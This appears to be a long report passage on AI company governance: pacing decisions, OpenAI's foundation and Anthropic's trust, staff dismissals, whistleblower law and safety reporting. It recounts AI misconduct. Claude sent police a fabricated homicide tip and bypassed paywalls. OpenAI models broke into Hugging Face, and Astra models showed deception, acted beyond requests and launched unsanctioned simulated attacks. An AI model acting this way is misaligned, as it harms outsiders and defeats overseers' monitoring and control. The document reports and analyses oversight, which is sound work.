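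OpenAI's framework has also given the company a reason to slow down. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* stronger monitoring and containment during training. It did so partly because of preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking.

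### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic also had two incidents during evaluations that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to "a failure of operational security" and to flaws in its models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its models. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

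Anthropic's logs still contained another incident. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which contained the police department's tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

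Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms. On October 9 the company disclosed the tip along with other unintended actions, in which Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that sites charged for. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

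The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The practical harm was small because the notification email had gone to spam and the department never passed the tip on for investigation. But the people at risk were outsiders, and if the false lead had reached a detective, it could have wasted time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

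Anthropic did not find the tip in its test logs until September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By that account, 72 of the 83 days between the tip and the public disclosure passed before the company knew about it, so the main failure was weak monitoring rather than secrecy. Anthropic could have set up a simple alert for messages sent to police or government websites without any new science. No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic had asked for better monitoring of this test and been refused, as employees at OpenAI reportedly were. Based on what is known, Anthropic was careless but did not knowingly cut corners.

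The disclosure is also evidence of candor. The police had not noticed the tip, and it might never have become known if Anthropic had not searched its own logs. Publishing it brought Anthropic bad headlines that a less thorough or less open company would have avoided.

### The delayed training run

Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced a more expensive precaution, the delay of at least six weeks mentioned earlier. It moved the first stage of its next model's training, called pretraining, from November to January. In his November 30 essay, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

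The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, one of several voluntary steps listed in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As another, experimental step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

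Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training to improve its security, much as the old policy might have required. This time, however, Anthropic itself chose the timing, the length and the standard. Under the old policy, outsiders could have cited a published rule to argue that a pause was due. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar criticism of the temporary slowdowns earlier in the year, telling Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

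The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the pressure explanation, in which no company can slow down alone. But Anthropic may have been under less pressure than usual because its main rival, OpenAI, had also slowed some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. According to another part of the comment on StanislavKrym's post, that slowdown was roughly as long as Anthropic's delay.

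Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had gone public only on November 19, raising $81 billion. One day's trading doesn't show that investors valued the extra safety work. They may have been reacting to other news, or have thought the delay too small to matter.

There is some reason to think the delay had only a small effect on Anthropic's progress. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, a year in which all progress stopped for six weeks would still bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as the previous year. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining one model might naturally spend the next weeks refining it. Anthropic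 has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and they could answer this question if they are free to publish what they see.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic can continue its research with the models it already has, while its rivals carry on as before. One company's restraint also had a limited effect in Gan's model of three companies.

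The estimate alone doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. Anthropic said its purpose was to protect and align one particular model. If the extra weeks prevent a theft of that model's weights, they could greatly reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. But Amodei also wants to give the world more time, and wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. A delay of two or three days contributes almost nothing to that goal.

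The 14-day wait should have a larger effect because it recurs with every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model of accelerating AI research. In that model, a 14-day wait postpones artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses humans, by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the lower end of Amodei's proposal for the industry, postpones it by 126 days. Waiting slows researchers only a little because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

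Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks the new speed should have been 85. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations, and resume it slowly only if China was determined to race regardless.

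Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, which is much the same obstacle Anthropic has described. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together, but did not ask their employers to promise more.

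## Boards, trusts and dissenting staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, and nobody outside the company's management is known to have required it. A stronger check would be someone with the power to stop a release the managers want. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body with some of that power. OpenAI's is a charitable foundation with a safety committee, and Anthropic's is a trust that chooses directors. Employees can also act as an informal check by objecting, warning outsiders or leaving.

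### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. The non-profit's directors controlled the subsidiary and owed their legal duty to the mission. Microsoft invested billions of dollars without getting a vote on the board.

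On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors used the board's strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to accept. Many had money at stake as well as loyalties, because the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

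No particular release prompted Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the decision for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than a concern about product safety. In an interview that May, Toner, one of the four directors, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. If she is right, the board knew too little to use its power over safety, whatever its reasons for dismissing him.

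OpenAI's investors had no votes, but they could still put pressure on the board. Microsoft supplied the company's computing power and could hire its staff, so directors who held out might have been left with little means of pursuing OpenAI's mission.

### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan.

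In October 2025 OpenAI instead turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation through a special class of shares. The conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

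| Power | Who has it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The foundation's board | Only two of the foundation's directors have to stay off the company's board |
| Require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allow it | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The committee depends on the company for most of its information |
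| Decide safety and security questions on the mission alone, ignoring shareholders' returns | The company's directors and the committee | Somebody must first treat the question as one of safety |
| Approve a sale of the company, a change of mission or new voting shares | The foundation's board | California gets 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission; the foundation may give up its special shares |

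The committee's power to halt a release is unusually strong on paper, because it does not have to show that a model has crossed any danger threshold. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, which could help with the problem Toner described.

The rule about ignoring shareholders' returns is less clear. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls it "a critical foundational requirement", but Aguilar and Bracy (2026) object in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's articles do not define safety and security decisions. The memorandum partly fills this gap by counting everything the committee's members do in that role as such a decision. However, a decision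 that looks commercial may never reach the committee, even if it affects safety work. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's leaders set GPT-4o's launch date before testing began, and the date determined how long the testers had.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its ...". The 2023 dismissal might count as an attempt, but it failed, so it hardly weakens his point. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has stopped several launches or none.

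OpenAI has cancelled at least one launch. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

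The decision probably hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but weaker evidence that the committee works, because an executive explained the decision and it is unclear what part, if any, the committee played.

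Jackson gives OpenAI credit but considers it "incredibly worrying" that a company makes such a decision alone, when it profits from having the best model and its rivals may be less careful. He also points to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI itself set the standard it used to release Astra and shelve the next model.

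A board or committee can act only on what staff find out. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team in July. The team had one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's foundation now has a financial reason not to halt a release, as outside investors do. Aguilar and Bracy put the foundation's stake at 26%, which is worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation given by Fortune (2026). If halting a release cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $11 billion. Its directors are supposed to disregard such a loss, but it would reduce what the foundation could spend on its other work.

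OpenAI also needs outside money. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and the analyst Nate Elliott told Fortune that it had few other sources of the "enormous capital" it needs. Altman said in September that the company would not list that year, according to SmartAsset. Aguilar and Bracy want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make OpenAI disclose how the foundation's control could hurt shareholders. Disclosure would inform investors, but it could also lead them to pay less for shares because the foundation can block the company's plans. The California attorney general has confirmed to Aguilar and Bracy's coalition that an investigation of OpenAI is under way.

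### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic was built as a for-profit company and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors. The number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

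Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 added other special shares. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, sets out five classes.

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Right to share in any profits paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
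| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

An investor who bought a tenth of all Class A shares would have about 5% of the votes on general matters. The founders would win even if every outside shareholder opposed them. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that this control could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns, but also leaves decisions about safety to a small group.

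The trust's control over the board is less secure than it looks. In Anthropic's original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained influence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left.

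Even at full strength, the trust has no general power to stop a release. The trustees can advise the board and choose most of its members, so to stop a release they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The trust's closest power to a veto comes from the 2026 safety policy, which requires it to approve some risk reports.

The trust's known actions are board appointments. It chose Jay Kreps, who co-founded the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a large technology company, but neither is known for work in AI safety, which fits Mowshowitz's view that the trust is "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before changing it, but the company still dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. No public record shows the trustees objecting to that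 change or overruling management on anything else.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, $2 million is about 22,500 shares. The directors also have a strong defense if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not decide irrationally. At OpenAI, by contrast, the attorneys general can act for the public against its foundation.

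Anthropic's investors therefore have little influence through votes, but they could have considerable influence through money. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. Several suppliers bought shares. Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers it loans to pay for that equipment, bought about $1 billion worth. Google invested about $10 billion, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it by the same amount.

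Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and had $131 billion in funds before the listing. With the new money it has about $248 billion, less than a third of what it has promised to pay. The rest must come from customers or more investors, so a long pause would be expensive even if no shareholder can order the company to end it.

Mowshowitz thinks the registration statement plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and presents slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its training run. This suggests the founders can still accept some cost to the business, though they made the decision rather than the trust.

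### Leaving or staying

The 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed that employees could defeat a board when nearly all of them acted together. They acted to restore the chief executive, not to stop a product. Most employees who object on safety grounds do so alone or in small groups.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

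A resignation is a fairly credible warning because the person gives up a well-paid job, but it is also hard to interpret. Robinson knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI turned its test results into published reports, yet a complaint about a broken culture could refer to anything from skipped tests to rude managers.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, urged more safety-minded employees to quit the frontier labs. The general case for leaving is that safety staff make a company look more responsible than it is and help it build more capable models, while managers remain free to ignore them. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would be an example, since by their account nothing changed until after the July incident.

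The case for worried employees staying depends on what would happen without them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had staff who tested the model for deception and leaders who accepted the result. If the most worried employees leave, less worried people may replace them, and the next bad result may be taken less seriously. This would be adverse selection among employees rather than sellers. Some people with serious fears do stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk, the same newsletter reported.

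Resignations a few at a time could make a lab less careful, while a credible threat by many people to leave together could make it more careful. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and can replace five a month. If two leave each month, it never falls behind, and the only change is that its most worried researchers are gone. If 60 leave at once, it needs a year to replace them and may have to postpone a launch. The 1,386 employees who signed the July statement on pacing AI development did not threaten to leave together.

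### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who stay and object may lose their jobs. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling such information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

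The three fired researchers replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, denying that they had mishandled anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the way people had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promises to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models.

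The next day, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave few details. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

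In both accounts, Balesni evidently shared material outside the company and Korbak talked to METR. The accounts differ on whether the information was sensitive and whether the three had permission. A company has good reasons to keep model weights, security flaws and customers' data from even friendly outsiders. Nobody outside the company can tell which version is right without the policies, the messages and METR's account of what it received.

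The dismissals could discourage warnings even if they were justified. Employees who are unsure what contact with outside evaluators is allowed will probably say less than the rules permit. Clearer rules would help. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes assessments by METR and three other organizations inside the company. The assessment protocols cover discussions with employees and how to resolve disputes.

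### What whistleblower law protects

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and could cancel the shares of those who refused. After Vox reported this, Altman apologized and the company released former employees from the agreement. Legal protection for employees who criticize a company still matters, because the company can reverse a policy change like this one.

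The most specific protection comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for making certain reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
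- The company has broken the act itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee can report a broken promise without proving that a catastrophe was likely.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell their directors and officers about those reports at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

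The law's main limit is that it protects reports only to certain recipients: the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Conversations with a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR are not covered. On its face, the act would have protected the OpenAI employees who wrote to executives about monitoring, if they held jobs the act covers and believed the danger was serious enough to qualify. It would not have protected their conversations with the New York Times, and Korbak's contacts with METR appear to fall outside it too.

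Other laws fill some of the gaps. Anthropic has been subject to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act since its listing. The act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so if Anthropic misled investors about its safety work, an employee could report that without showing any danger to life. The SEC also accepts reports about private companies, so OpenAI's staff can report to it too. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

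None of these laws helps much with the hardest disagreements. For example, an employee may think a week of testing is too short. If the company never promised more, the employee has no broken rule to report and may not be able to show a catastrophic risk.

### What nursing homes suggest about ownership

It is hard to tell whether foundations and trusts change what AI companies do. OpenAI had the same structure when executives put release dates ahead of better monitoring and when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have no comparable body, but they also differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in their products, founders and sources of income. There are too few companies to separate the effect of structure from the effects of other differences.

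Health care offers a larger sample. Economists have long argued that non-profit ownership is most useful when buyers cannot judge quality. In the earlier lemons example, a seller could save 40 on each sale by secretly skipping careful work. A non-profit's managers could save the same 40, but the law forbids them to pay it out to owners, so they have less reason to skip the work.

Nursing homes suit this argument because residents are often too ill to judge or complain about their care. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore and colleagues, 2009) reviews 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant differences favored non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other 39 had less consistent results. The paper also combines results for the four most common measures.

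| Measure | Non-profit homes compared with for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or quality of staffing | 11% higher | 7% to 14% higher |
| Odds that a resident has bedsores | 9% lower | 17% to 2% lower |
| Odds that staff physically restrain a resident | 7% lower | 18% lower to 5% higher |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 10% fewer | 22% fewer to 4% more |

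Of the four differences, only those in staffing and bedsores are statistically significant, and both are modest. If 100 of every 1,000 residents in for-profit homes had bedsores, about 92 of every 1,000 in non-profit homes would. Many for-profit homes would still do better than many non-profit ones.

These studies compared homes that already existed, so healthier residents or better managers may have chosen the non-profit ones. Grabowski and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of nursing home ownership on the quality of post-acute care*, dealt with part of this problem by using the distance between patients and nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one is non-profit should have little to do with how ill they are. In a national group of patients newly admitted after a hospital stay, those in non-profit homes still returned to hospital less often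 within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning.

This is reasonable evidence that ownership can have a modest effect on hidden quality, but it applies only partly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike a non-profit nursing home, both may distribute profits to shareholders, and many of their employees own shares, so the profit motive that non-profit status weakens remains in both companies. A foundation or trust is meant to restrain that motive from above, but not to remove it. Nursing homes also don't compete for a prize worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and their staff cannot threaten to move together to a single rich investor within a weekend.

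## What companies' own safety reports and research measure

Researchers could compare nursing homes because inspectors and hospitals recorded what happened to the residents. AI developers, however, mostly choose what to test and what to publish. A company's published report may look complete even if the company skipped safety work or did it badly.

### A model that came out before its safety report

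Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone on March 25, 2025, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported that Google published no model card. Gemini's head of product explained on April 3 that the company considered the release "experimental".

Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul ten months earlier. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists the relevant promises in its timeline *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part. The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforced them.

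Google published a six-page card on April 16, when it released essentially the same model as a "preview". The card did not mention outside testers. On April 28 Google added that there had been outside testers, but did not name them. A longer report followed in June.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a fixed schedule, and name all outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis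 as testers. But by Google's account, the institute received the model only after the public release.

Whether the report was late depends partly on what counts as deploying a model. Google said it had tested the model internally before the release, and neither promise included a deadline for publishing results. But calling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous when anyone can use it.

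The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised to explain what part governments played, and Fortune asked it directly in April, so Google knew the explanation was missing. It gave no clear answer until August. No public evidence shows whether it held back to save time, to keep up with rivals or for some other reason, so it is hard to say whether this was cutting corners.

Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", while promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o. A company that can choose which releases its promise to report covers can keep that promise without publishing anything.

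Google's later documents are fuller and more timely. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates both the card and the model to November 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on October 1 that a select group of cybersecurity specialists got access first to the next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general access on October 13, and Google published a post about the model's safety the same day.

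Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers independent outside testing for several kinds of risk. The parliamentarians' letter and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in the same month, may each have contributed to the change.

### Testing before and after safeguards

To judge how dangerous a model is, a reader needs to know what it could do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), published by the research organization FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that companies should test and report both.

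Tests that a developer runs before adding safeguards show how much harm could follow if someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards, retrains it, or steals its weights. Tests run afterward show whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests, including those from people who try hard to get around the refusals. If a model seems safe only because it knows little, a developer that never tests its safeguards won't know whether they would be good enough for a more capable successor.

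Most of the companies that Bowen and colleagues examined reported only one kind of test, though not all the same kind. Anthropic gave results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, a term it did not clearly define, but not for the versions with full safeguards. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 with full safeguards but not for a low-refusal version. OpenAI reported both for o1 but had not yet done so for o3. Meta said only, and vaguely, that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1. Alibaba published basic tests of its finished model, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

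The researchers then tested the approach on four models. They first asked questions that involved potentially dangerous chemistry but were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with | Both multiplied together |
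|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 35–38% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% | At most 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% | At most 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% | At most 7% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often a model would answer a dangerous request correctly, assuming it is equally accurate on both kinds of question. The o1 model looks as dangerous as GPT-4o when judged only by knowledge, and about as safe as Gemini when judged only by refusals. But if someone got past all the safeguards, o1 could answer more than 70% of the requests correctly and Gemini only 45%.

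Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation. They had no access to models without safeguards, and a good score on chemistry questions does not mean a model could help someone make a working weapon. So the result for GPT-4o does not show that OpenAI's week of catastrophic-risk tests missed anything.

A company might keep the results of tests run before safeguards are added private, so that criminals don't learn which model would help them most. Bowen and colleagues suggest that it should at least disclose whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to test models without safeguards, under strict security. The security matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

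For hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers separate tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

### What company researchers write about

Safety reports cover one model at a time, while research papers show more broadly what a company studies and is willing to publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authorship.

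The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% versus 12%), but they concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with a group of high-risk topics from real-world use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

The universities published more than twice as many papers, so the table converts the counts into rates per 1,000 papers on generative AI.

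| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Behavior, including flattery, persuasion and addictiveness | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. This is consistent with companies mainly studying the faults that lose them sales, since misinformation often harms people who aren't customers.

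The other rows fit that explanation less well. Universities have no chatbot to sell, yet they wrote about behavior just as rarely. Neither group's papers on behavior covered addiction or users forming relationships with AI, although such a relationship is central to the Raines' lawsuit.

The counts are also small, with only six company papers on behavior in total, and they depend on keywords in titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, so their method would not count the dozen or so pages on harmful manipulation in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. Their data end a few weeks before OpenAI's flattery update, which gave every developer a reason to study the subject.

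### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even when a company tests the right subject, a better score may not reflect any safety work. If a new model scores ten points higher on a safety test, the company may have made it safer, or the model may just be larger and better at tests in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to check.

They took 26 chat models and 12 general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Without ties, this measure, Spearman's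 correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For comparison, the correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, is 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

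| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
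| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

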